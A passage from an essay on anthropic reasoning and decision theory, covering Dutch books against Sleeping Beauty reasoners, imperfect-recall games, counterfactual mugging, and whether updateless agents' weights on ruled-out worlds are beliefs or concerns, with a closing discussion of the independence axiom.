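The Sunday bet is worth 1.5e on average, so she accepts it whatever she will believe on waking. When she wakes, an evidential Beauty who updates by SIA values the waking bet at

1/3 × (−20 + e) + 2/3 × 2 × (5 + e) = 5e/3,

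and accepts. She doubles the winnings on tails because she expects to make the same decision on both days. If she instead gives heads a probability of one half, the bet is worth

1/2 × (−20 + e) + 1/2 × 2 × (5 + e) = −5 + 1.5e,

so she refuses. A causal Beauty counts only the bet in front of her. With a credence of one third in heads, she values it at

1/3 × (−20 + e) + 2/3 × (5 + e) = −10/3 + e,

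and she refuses too.

A causal halfer also refuses this bet, but Christopher Hitchcock had already published a Dutch book against her in 2004. His Sunday bet loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and each waking bet wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If Beauty takes them all, she loses $5 either way. The table gives the value of one waking bet to each kind of Beauty.

| | Briggs's waking bet | Hitchcock's waking bet |
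|---|---|---|
| Evidential, credence 1/3 | 5e/3 | −10 |
| Evidential, credence 1/2 | −5 + 1.5e | −5 |
| Causal, credence 1/3 | −3.33 + e | −3.33 |
| Causal, credence 1/2 | −7.5 + e | 0 |

The causal halfer is indifferent to Hitchcock's waking bet, so the bookmaker only has to add a cent to the winnings to get the halfer to accept it. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer answer, replies that causal decision theory is unsuitable for this problem.

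This is the same pattern as in the calculator case. Judged from Sunday, a bet's payoff if the coin lands tails should count twice, because Beauty then wakes and bets twice. Causal thirders and evidential halfers count it twice, evidential thirders count it four times, and causal halfers count it once. Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books in problems like this one.

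An evidential thirder who took only the waking bets would still lose 5 − 1.5e on average, because she would lose 20 − e on heads and win 10 + 2e on tails. The Sunday bet is slightly favourable, and its only other effect is to even out the two results, which makes the loss certain.

### The room she did not wake in

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops this assumption and finds a Dutch book against both halfers and thirders who follow evidential decision theory.

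Beauty now wakes on both days and sees only the colour of her room. On Tuesday she still doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The two coins give four equally likely worlds. On Sunday, the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins 22 if the second coin lands on "grey" and loses 20 if it lands on "opposite". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that wins 9 on "opposite" and loses 24 on "grey".

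| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Monday waking bet | −24 | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| Tuesday waking bet | none | 9 | 9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose that Beauty wakes in a white room. She can exclude the last world. Each of the others contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of one third. A causal Beauty values the waking bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. An evidential Beauty thinks she would decide the same way in a black room, since the bets treat white and black alike. She values accepting at

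2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4,

and accepts. She would do the same in a black room, so she always ends up losing 2.

Judged from Sunday, her mistake comes from ruling out a world. Accepting in a black room wins money in the two middle worlds and loses it only in the last one. From a white room, she counts the black-room winnings but has excluded the only world with a black-room loss. Conitzer describes this as evaluating the bet on a biased selection of cases. If she kept all four worlds at their prior weight, accepting the waking bets would be worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, and she would refuse. Someone who has proved Y₁, half of the mathematical statement, makes the same mistake by excluding the world where only the other group finds a proof and bets.

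An evidential Beauty could avoid the sure loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. If c is the strength of this evidential link, accepting is worth 6c − 2, so she still accepts when c is above one third. Conitzer thinks it would be unreasonable to deny the link altogether. If we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference. Beauty might learn from a brain scan that she uses different parts of her brain to decide in white rooms and in black ones, and then the bets would not guarantee a loss. But another scan might show that room colour has no influence on her decisions, and one such case is enough for the argument.

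In Conitzer's case, the bookmaker doesn't need to know more than Beauty does to make her lose. He can sleep and forget whenever she does, and she accepts his bets even if she knows his whole strategy in advance. Hitchcock's method of taking money from a causal thirder does require the bookmaker to know more. He sells her a bet on heads on Sunday and a bet on tails on Monday only, so he has to know when it is Monday, and a Beauty who understood his plan could infer the day from his offer.

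Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people, one who wakes whenever she would have woken in a white room and another who wakes whenever she would have woken in a black room. They reason alike, can't communicate, and bet from a joint account that both want to increase. They lose the same $2. Conitzer is more cautious about calling the pair irrational, since rational people in a prisoner's dilemma can also end up with a result that is worse for everyone. But these two share the same goal, unlike the prisoners, whose aims conflict.

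### When choices on waking match the best plan

The Dutch books show that some combinations of belief and decision theory fail, but it is harder to say when a combination will lead to the policy that was best *ex ante*. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies two combinations for agents that forget. One pairs evidential decision theory with generalised double halving, which updates like SSA with a minimal reference class. The other pairs causal decision theory with generalised thirding, which updates like SIA.

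Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that evidential decision theory with minimal updating can match the policy that is best according to the prior. As DiGiovanni understands it, the proof requires that other agents act identically to you if and only if they are in exactly your epistemic situation, and that you care about their payoffs as much as your own. The coloured rooms case violates the first requirement, because Beauty acts the same way in situations she can tell apart.

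*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) proves that a causal thirder maximises her prior expected payout in additive games, even if she has different information at different wakings. In these games, Beauty's acts don't change how often she wakes or what she sees later, and her total payout is the sum of a separate amount for each act. A thirder's credence in each waking that she can't distinguish from the present one is proportional to the prior probability of the world containing it. The best act by these credences therefore also maximises what those wakings contribute to the prior expected payout. Since she can always refuse every bet, her policy can't be certain to lose.

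Outside additive games, even a causal thirder can do badly. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example in which a player reaches the same choice up to three times and can't tell whether she has faced it before. Continuing three times pays 1, continuing twice and then leaving pays 10, and leaving sooner pays nothing. If she continues each time with probability c, her expected payoff is

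10 × c² × (1 − c) + c³,

which is highest, at about 1.83, when c is about 0.74. But suppose she expects to leave at every point. Continuing just this once gains her nothing, because she would leave at the next point. So always leaving, which pays nothing, is also a policy that a causal agent has no reason to abandon. The best policy is always stable in this sense, but not every stable policy is the best one. An evidential player avoids this trap by treating her present choice of c as her choice at all three points.

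Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether the causal approach can be extended to predictors. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is right 75% of the time. We can model it as tossing a coin, then either filling the opaque box at random or simulating the agent to see what it does. An agent facing the boxes doesn't know whether it is the real agent or the simulation. By thirding, it gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, so taking one box is better by

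1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

If a simulated agent cares about the real agent's money, a causal agent that might be the simulation takes one box, because its choice might cause the predictor to fill that box. A causal halfer assigns only a 1/4 probability to being the simulation. That is enough to favor one box here, but if the visible prize were $400,000, the halfer would take both, although taking one would still be better according to the prior probabilities.

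Cooper and colleagues generalise this with a function from the probability that the agent acts in a certain way to the probability that a predictor or another agent responds in a certain way. If the function is a suitable polynomial, the agent can model the dependence exactly with a fixed number of simulations. For any continuous function, there is a series of increasingly accurate simulation models whose causal policies approach those that are best according to the prior. If the function is also differentiable, the agent can be assigned self-locating beliefs that make the best policies acceptable to a causal agent without supposing any simulations.

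The approach fails for some functions with jumps, such as when a predictor treats an agent that always takes one box quite differently from one that does so 99.9% of the time. Cooper and colleagues show that, in some such cases, no reasonable way of assigning self-locating beliefs makes the best policy acceptable to a causal agent. They also have to assume that the other agents' actions at different times are independent once those agents' policies are fixed.

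Under the same approach, a causal agent would pay Omega in counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by simulating the agent being told "tails". The agent would then be equally likely to be the real one on tails or the simulated one on heads, and paying would have an expected value of $4,950. But an agent that reasons this way hasn't ruled out heads, so the approach doesn't support the view that heads should still count for someone who is certain the coin landed tails.

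### Whether waking Beauty should follow Sunday's plan

DiGiovanni accepts that an evidential thirder who hadn't bound herself would take all of Briggs's bets, but he denies that this is a mistake. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, taking only the Sunday bet is worth 1.5e and taking every bet is worth −5 + 3e, so she commits to refusing the waking bets and avoids the certain loss. She would pay up to the difference, 5 − 1.5e, to be able to bind herself.

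If she hasn't bound herself, DiGiovanni thinks she should take the waking bet whether or not she took the one on Sunday. It helps to look at her position when she wakes. Let e be $1, and suppose she has taken the Sunday bet. If she accepts the waking bet, she will certainly lose $2 overall. If she refuses, she will win $17 on heads and lose $14 on tails, which by her present credences is worth

1/3 × $17 − 2/3 × $14 ≈ −$3.67.

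She therefore prefers the certain loss. Refusing every bet would have been better, but she can no longer do that. She thinks the Sunday bet has probably lost, and she uses the waking bet to limit her losses.

DiGiovanni compares Beauty to an agent who first hears of Omega's deal after the coin has landed tails. But Beauty's position is harder to defend, because she once occupied the earlier viewpoint, knew about all the bets, and wanted the same thing then as now. She could also predict that she would wake with a credence of one third in heads. Waking rules out neither heads nor tails, so her loss can't be dismissed as belonging to a world that doesn't exist. She ends up poorer in the actual world, whereas an agent that refuses Omega keeps its $100 there.

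Defenders of dynamic consistency can reply that Beauty should do on waking what she would have planned on Sunday. They can add that someone who commits to ignoring her update whenever she can doesn't really use it, and shouldn't start using it just because she had no chance to commit. DiGiovanni answers, as before, that an agent that has bound itself has no decision left in which to use its update. Beauty can therefore believe that tails is twice as likely as heads, keep her commitment when she has one, and bet on tails when she doesn't.

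This shows that his view is consistent at each moment, but a defender of dynamic consistency wants consistency between moments. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects arguments that infer what it is rational to believe or prefer from how rational agents would behave over time. On a view like this, Sunday's Beauty has no more authority over waking Beauty than one of two bettors with a joint account has over the other. Economists have found that memory loss can make the two viewpoints conflict even when the agent's preferences stay the same. Battigalli (1997) reports Piccione and Rubinstein's finding that a forgetful agent may not want to carry out the plan that was best *ex ante*.

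The updateless reply doesn't rely on consistency and takes as basic that a choice should belong to the policy that is best by the prior. DiGiovanni doesn't claim to refute this norm, but thinks the Dutch book should show more than that people who accept the norm choose differently from an updateful agent. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends that AI agents and teams take the earlier viewpoint and judge an act by its effect on the overall payoff expected before the game starts. This viewpoint also has a technical advantage, because it lets an agent evaluate acts in situations its policy never reaches. An agent judging from within such a situation would have to form beliefs conditional on an event with probability zero.

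Unless we assume dynamic consistency or the updateless norm, a sure loss proves only that one whole plan is bad. Taking all of Briggs's bets is worse in every world than taking none, so nobody choosing between those two plans on Sunday should take them all, even if they doubt the coin is fair. A bookmaker who knows no more than Beauty can also exploit her if she can't bind herself. But the loss doesn't show which bet she should have refused, or that her credence on waking was wrong. The Sunday bet was worth taking whatever she would do later, and the waking bet was worth taking given what she believed when she woke.

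Someone who accepts the updateless norm doesn't need a certain loss to reject the waking bets, because those bets already lose money on average under the prior. A certain loss matters more to someone who wants Beauty's choices to be consistent with each other but doesn't want to rely on a prior for the coin.

### Whether beliefs should answer to bets

The Dutch book is also an argument about what Beauty should believe. Some people who reject updating hold a view DiGiovanni calls pragmatism, which says you should adopt an update rule only if the decisions you make by acting on it meet standards such as avoiding sure losses. On this view, Briggs's bets would count against thirding if evidential decision theory is correct. DiGiovanni's objection to letting beliefs depend on decision theory and values applies here too, because Beauty would have to move from thirding to halfing as she grew more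 confident in evidential decision theory.

He also argues that pragmatism doesn't favour evidential decision theory with minimal updating, because that combination loses in the coloured rooms and can give the wrong odds in the red-jacket case. A commenter objected that one theory's flaws don't excuse another's. That is fair if DiGiovanni is defending thirding as a way to bet well, but he is arguing that betting success doesn't select his opponents' preferred rule. Neither case counts against an updateless agent. In the coloured rooms, it would take the Sunday bet and refuse the waking bets, for an average gain of $1.

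The coloured rooms raise another difficulty for pragmatism. When Beauty wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders agree that "opposite" has a probability of 2/3. An evidential Beauty would refuse the waking bet only if she lowered this probability below 4/7. It would be odd to say she should, because the only reason to change an otherwise uncontroversial probability would be to correct for how she counts her choices.

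Conitzer gives a similar warning about causal decision theory. In his example, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time, with no memory of the other wakings. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two choices match. Pressing Right now then earns her $100 more than pressing Left, whichever button she presses the other two times. If she follows causal decision theory, she therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have earned her $200.

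Conitzer then adds a coin that leaves this game unchanged 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, Beauty instead gets $100 for each press of Left. A causal Beauty with the correct probabilities still presses Right and gets $99 on average. If she swapped the probabilities, she would press Left and get $201 on average, but the extra money would not make those beliefs correct.

DiGiovanni thinks beliefs need no justification from betting, and asks whether someone who only ever made one decision would have no reason to believe anything. His own argument for updating splits the probability of having a certain observation in world w into two factors:

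P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) × the share of observers in w who observe x.

This treats you as equally likely to be any of the observers in w. If your probability of existing in a world is proportional to its number of observers, the result is SIA. If you were certain to exist in any world with suitable conditions, the result is SSA with all observers in the reference class. The same commenter objected that DiGiovanni simply assumes you are equally likely to be any observer. DiGiovanni calls the assumption only a plausible alternative to the view that you were always going to be the person you are.

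Some arguments about Beauty's credence don't start from bets. Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* represents the problem in a standard Bayesian framework and finds that the thirder answer satisfies the usual principles of rationality. Ackermans's *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of one half. Learning that the researchers have woken her today should then lower that probability. If these arguments succeed, an evidential Beauty has good reason to be a thirder, but she will still lose money to Briggs's bookmaker unless she binds herself or stops using her updated credences to choose.

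Conitzer suggests that bets would reveal beliefs more reliably if Beauty cared only about the next few minutes and received chocolate right after each choice. In an additive game, her choices at other wakings would not affect anything she wanted, so evidential and causal reasoning would agree. But he doubts that such a restricted case could teach us much more than the original question about her credence does.

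## Is the weight of a ruled-out world a belief or a concern?

Beauty's bets are a poor guide to what she believes, because they also depend on what she wants. The same is true of the agent that pays Omega $100 after seeing tails. The agent must still give the heads world some weight in its decision, but it needn't think there is any chance the coin landed heads.

Suppose that, after the agent has seen tails, a bystander who knows nothing of Omega offers to bet on how the coin landed. An updateful agent will stake all it has on tails. An updateless agent will do the same, because a bet it accepts only after seeing tails changes nothing in the heads world. Both agents know the coin landed tails, but they differ over whether a gain in the heads world is a reason to give up $100 in the tails world. This could be a difference in what they care about. On this reading, the weight of one half that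 the updateless agent gives to heads measures how much the heads world matters to it, not how likely it now thinks heads is. That weight equals the agent's credence in heads before the toss.

### Two copies and a button

Christiano suggested this reading in his post on the calculator bet, though he was less sure of it than of the rest of his argument. In his example, you split into two copies, A and B, who then live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Both worlds exist, like two distant planets. Each copy has a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens.

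At first neither copy knows its letter. An evidential agent that cares only about its own money expects the other copy to do as it does. If both press, it loses $1 if it is A and gains $2 if it is B, so pressing is worth

0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $2 = $0.50,

and it presses. Then each copy sees its letter. B's choice makes no difference. A now knows that pressing will cost it $1 and that the $2 will go to someone else. If A values B's money at a fraction k of its own, pressing is worth 2k − 1 dollars to it, so it presses when k is above one half. A selfish A refuses, and an A that cares equally about both copies presses. They would agree about every fact in the case.

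Christiano thinks this explains why agents would want to become updateless. Any two agents can gain by committing to value each other's welfare, and A and B are unusually well placed to do so because they start out identical and the fair terms are obvious. If both simply want as much happiness as possible, they don't need an agreement.

The case is harder if only one copy exists and a fair coin decides which. If only A exists, pressing costs A $1. If only B exists, B receives $2 provided A would have pressed. This is counterfactual mugging with smaller sums. Christiano admits it feels strange for A to give up a real dollar for a B that doesn't exist, but he suspects the trouble lies in the word "exist". If B's payment depends on A's decision, in what sense does A not exist in B's world? Whatever determines the payment has to follow A's reasoning, including the step where A concludes that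 it exists and B doesn't.

As with l-zombies, this is a good reason to doubt that A can prove its own existence but a weaker reason to care about B. An updateful agent can accept that the same reasoning would mislead it in the other world and still ask why it should therefore pay a dollar in this one.

A commenter on Christiano's post separated two questions: whether you would help a recent copy of yourself that has had one different experience, and whether you would help a version of yourself that most people would say doesn't exist.

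| | Helps a seemingly non-existent version | Does not help a seemingly non-existent version |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a diverged copy | Cares about all versions, as an updateless agent does | Cares only about copies that exist in the ordinary sense |
| Does not help a diverged copy | Cares only about versions with some special connection to it | Selfish |

The commenter thought it was reasonable to help in both cases, and that a selfish agent might sensibly help in neither. The commenter suggested that helping in either case but not the other might rest on confusions about existence or personal identity.

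That seems too quick when applied to the agent that helps only copies that exist. We wouldn't normally call someone confused for giving generously to strangers abroad but nothing to people who were never born, and DiGiovanni's updateful agent can have the same attitude. The agent needn't be selfish to refuse Omega. If it planned to give all its money to charity, it would still keep the $100, because it thinks no charity will ever receive the $10,000.

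### Updating as indifference

Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author, tried restating updating itself as a kind of indifference. The agent keeps its prior, but counts any world where nobody has its present experience as worth zero. In counterfactual mugging, paying is then worth

0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50,

and refusing is worth $0. An agent that conditions on tails gets −$100 and $0, which is the same comparison multiplied by two. Whenever the probability of having the experience doesn't depend on the choice, the two methods always recommend the same act. The agent's choice therefore can't show whether the heads world has lost its probability or its importance.

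Fallenstein rejected both methods because of a case where the choice does affect what the agent experiences. Omega wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a box with a button that will do nothing except hurt you. Omega hands over the box in only two situations: humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. Your choice has no effect on humanity's fate. Suppose that each fate has a prior probability of one half, that Omega's predictions are 99% reliable, that humanity's survival is worth 1,000 to you, and that the pain costs you 1. (In Fallenstein's version the pain was extreme, but she later agreed that losing a dollar would have made the point just as well.)

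| | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| By the prior | 499.5 | 500 |
| Conditioned on having the box | 989 | 10 |
| By the prior, counting worlds without the box as zero | 494.5 | 5 |

An updateless agent doesn't press. An updateful evidential agent does, because pressing is excellent news about humanity, just as paying was good news for the AI investor that received the letter. The indifferent agent also presses. It knows it can't save humanity, but it can affect which worlds contain its present experience, and it cares only about those worlds.

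Fallenstein allowed that someone could have such preferences, and that pressing would then be right for them, but she didn't think people do. Having them would mean not caring at all about someone who was exactly like you until five seconds ago but didn't get the box from Omega.

She also pointed out that the indifferent agent's choices can depend on where the zero of its utility scale lies, which shouldn't matter. For example, suppose that Omega creates the agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a button, and that the world is worth 3 with the agent in it and 5 without. The agent counts the world without it as 0, so it presses. Subtracting 10 from both values makes them −7 and −5, but the agent still counts the world without it as 0, so it no longer presses. Neither of these problems arises in counterfactual mugging, where the chance of seeing tails is one half whatever the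 agent would do.

### Caring a little about the other world

Dai asked Fallenstein whether an agent could be somewhere between the two positions and care less about a ruled-out world without being completely indifferent to it. Let w be the share of its prior weight that such a world keeps. With a fair coin, an agent that has seen tails pays $100 for a reward of R dollars on heads when

w × R > 100.

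An agent pays for a chance at Nesov's $10,000 reward if w is above 0.01, but for the $101 reward in Dai's example, w must be above about 0.99. A fully updateless agent would pay in both cases, and an agent that cares half as much about the heads world would pay only when the reward is $10,000. In the card game, Alice gives up 25¢ by hiding her low card and would save 75¢ if it were high, so she hides it when w is above one third.

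Dai also suggested that an agent's concern for others might be updateless while its concern for itself changes with what it observes. Such an agent might pay Omega if the reward would go to a charity, but not if it would go to the agent.

Partial concern reduces the conflict with one's earlier self but doesn't remove it. Before the toss, neither world is ruled out, so an agent with a w of 0.5 would commit itself to paying for any reward above $100. After seeing tails, it pays only if the reward is above $200. With a reward of $150, it would therefore want to bind itself before the toss, because it would refuse to pay after seeing tails. It is also unclear why a w of 0.5 would be more reasonable than one of 0.05.

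### The independence axiom

An agent with partial concern still values each world separately and adds up the results. Scott Garrabrant, in a comment from December 2022 that Kendiukhov (2026) quotes in *On The Independence Axiom*, thinks that concern for ruled-out worlds undermines the case for doing this. The usual justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, the agent chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The most disputed of these is the independence axiom. For any lotteries A, B and C, and any probability p above zero, an agent should prefer A to B if and only if it prefers

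p × A + (1 − p) × C to p × B + (1 − p) × C.

These expressions mean getting A (or B) with probability p and C otherwise. C is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. If a coin toss gives you C on heads and either A or B on tails, your preference between A and B shouldn't depend on what you would have got on heads.

Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows from two conditions on choices over time. One is dynamic consistency, which means carrying out your own plans. The other, which economists call consequentialism, means considering only what can still happen at each point. An agent that meets the second condition but violates independence will sometimes abandon its plan, and someone who foresees this can charge it for changing its mind. But an updateless agent rejects consequentialism. Machina made a similar objection on behalf of economists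 who reject expected utility. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports his argument that consequentialism is essentially independence again, applied to choices over time.

Machina's best-known example is in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997) explains the example: a mother has one treat and would be equally happy for Abigail or Benjamin to have it. She would rather toss a coin than choose between them, because that is fairer. This violates independence, which requires that if she is indifferent between the children, she is also indifferent between giving Benjamin the treat for certain and giving each child a 50% chance.

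She announces that Abigail will get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails, and the coin lands heads. Benjamin points out that she prefers a toss to simply choosing Abigail, so she should toss again. If she considered only what could still happen, he would be right, and she would have the same reason to toss again after every result. But she gives Abigail the treat because Benjamin had his chance, although he would have won only in a world she now knows isn't actual. If her policy had been to toss again on heads, Benjamin would have had a 75% chance from the start.

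Wakker argues that someone who chooses this way must also consider what she would have decided in the ruled-out world. Suppose a coin is tossed and, whichever way it lands, she chooses between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. Wakker scores the policies with a formula that gives extra weight to certainty. Taking the $40 on both sides scores 25.7, gambling on both sides 24.2, and doing one of each 23.9. So even with no predictor involved, after heads the $40 is better if she would have taken it on tails, and the gamble is better if she would have gambled on tails. Wakker would have her judge each option by its score when paired with the best choice on the other side, so she takes the $40. He accepts that some readers will see this as a reason to reject the whole approach.

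The mother and the agent that pays Omega have different reasons for considering a ruled-out world. The mother cares about how the two worlds compare, although nothing she does after heads affects what would have happened on tails. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent does on tails affects the reward on heads, so paying and refusing have no common part C, and the independence axiom doesn't apply to them in the usual way. A commenter on Kendiukhov's post noted that an updateless agent's preferences among whole policies can still satisfy independence. An agent can therefore pay Omega and maximise expected utility, as it does under the updateless formula.

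Garrabrant's argument removes one of the main reasons for an updateless agent to accept the independence axiom, but it does not show that the agent must violate it. He suggested that the agent could rank lotteries in some other way and adopt the policy that leads to the one it likes best, but he didn't claim to have a complete theory. Nesov added that an agent choosing a single policy once and for all has no other decisions for that choice to be consistent with. But he thought some kind of consistency between decisions was worth keeping, and counted this as a difficulty for purely updateless choice.

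### Being unsure where you are

Doubts about the axiom of independence helped lead to updateless decision theory. Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, argued that the axiom doesn't make sense when an agent is unsure where or when it is, as Beauty is when she wakes. Suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms. Button A gives you one vaccine and button B gives you another. Button C gives you A's vaccine if you are the original and B's if you are the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works.

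If you have no reason to favour either vaccine, A and B are equally good. For all you know, pressing C gives you a 50% chance of each vaccine, so by independence C should be no better than A or B. But if you both press C, you get different vaccines, which is clearly the best result. The value of your vaccine depends on which one the other person receives. You could instead describe the outcome as what happens to both of you, but then the probability that you are the original doesn't affect the decision.

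Nesov replied that the axiom fails for every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two agents will exist. Each can produce either one unit of what it values or three units of what the other values. Before the toss, the expected output for each agent's values is 0.5 units if each agent serves its own values and 1.5 if each serves the other's. A sceptic answered that the game is over once the coin has landed, and that if someone's possible futures seem to interact, that person has described them wrongly. The vaccine case doesn't refute the sceptic, because the original and the copy both exist.

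In the comments on Kendiukhov's post, Dai says that this discussion informed the updateless decision theory he proposed two months later. He used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty only as a placeholder, and as far as he knows, nobody has found the right replacement.

### Describing outcomes more fully

Kendiukhov would abandon expected utility in favour of resolute choice, which Edward McClennen developed in 1990. A resolute agent chooses the best plan for the whole sequence of possible events and then carries it out, even if a step looks bad when she reaches it. Because she always keeps to her plan, nobody can profit from getting her to change it.

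Elliott Thornley raised a dilemma for resolute choice. If the agent carries out a step that it would now prefer not to take, it acts against its own preferences. If it has changed its preferences to fit the plan, this doesn't defend the original ones. Kendiukhov answered that the agent has no conflict, because its preferences were always about the whole course of events. An updateless agent could say the same. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) likewise argues that if an agent values uncertain prospects for their own sake, and not only for their possible outcomes, its behaviour over time can't show that its preferences are irrational. But another reader of Kendiukhov's post thought that ignoring consequentialism has the same fault as being open to exploitation, because the agent passes up an option that it could have had and would now prefer.

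Thornley also objected that some apparent violations of independence come from describing outcomes in too little detail. Getting nothing when you had a 99% chance of a prize may be more disappointing than getting nothing when you never had much hope, so these are different outcomes. Likewise, the mother thinks it is better for Abigail to get the treat after a fair toss than because her mother picked her. Once we distinguish these outcomes, the mother no longer violates independence. Kendiukhov replied that if we can always add such details, no behaviour could violate the axiom, so we can't use it to show that a choice is irrational.

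If outcomes are described more fully, the agent that pays Omega can also count as updateful. After tails, it might distinguish between "I keep $100, and Omega would have paid me nothing on heads" and "I lose $100, and Omega would have paid me $10,000 on heads". If it prefers the second outcome, it can give heads a probability of zero, maximise expected utility using its updated beliefs, and still pay, so an observer couldn't tell it apart from an updateless agent.

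### Which concerns are reasonable

If the two agents differ only in what they care about, neither has made a mistake about the coin. Decision theory usually takes an agent's basic values as given, so it would give no grounds for calling either agent irrational. They could still argue about whether their values are reasonable. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggested that updating might be correct for people with indexical values, which refer to the person who holds them, such as wanting money for oneself. The commenter added that it might still be incorrect to have such values.

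In Omega's case, however, the two sides disagree about whether anything that happens in a non-actual world can be worth a real sacrifice. Indexical values don't explain the disagreement, since an updateful agent would refuse to pay even if all the money went to charity. Calling their attitudes concerns rather than beliefs doesn't give either side a reason to change.

The weights that an updateless agent uses would also be strange if they measured how much the agent cares about each world. If Omega's coin had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of landing heads, the agent would refuse to pay, because the possible reward would add only $10 to the expected value of a policy of paying, while the payment would subtract $99.90. A probability naturally depends on how the coin was weighted, but it is harder to see why someone who cares about her counterfactual self should care so much less because that self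 was less likely to exist.

Some disputes between the two sides don't seem to be about concern. In the calculator bet, both agents care equally about all the copies, who live in the same world, but disagree about whether to risk $1,000 to win $1. We could describe the updateful agent as caring 99 times as much about the copies if X is true, but it has no such preference. In Fallenstein's case, both agents want humanity to survive and want to avoid pain, but only one presses the button. Different values can't explain these disagreements, so the two sides still have to argue about how an agent should use its evidence.
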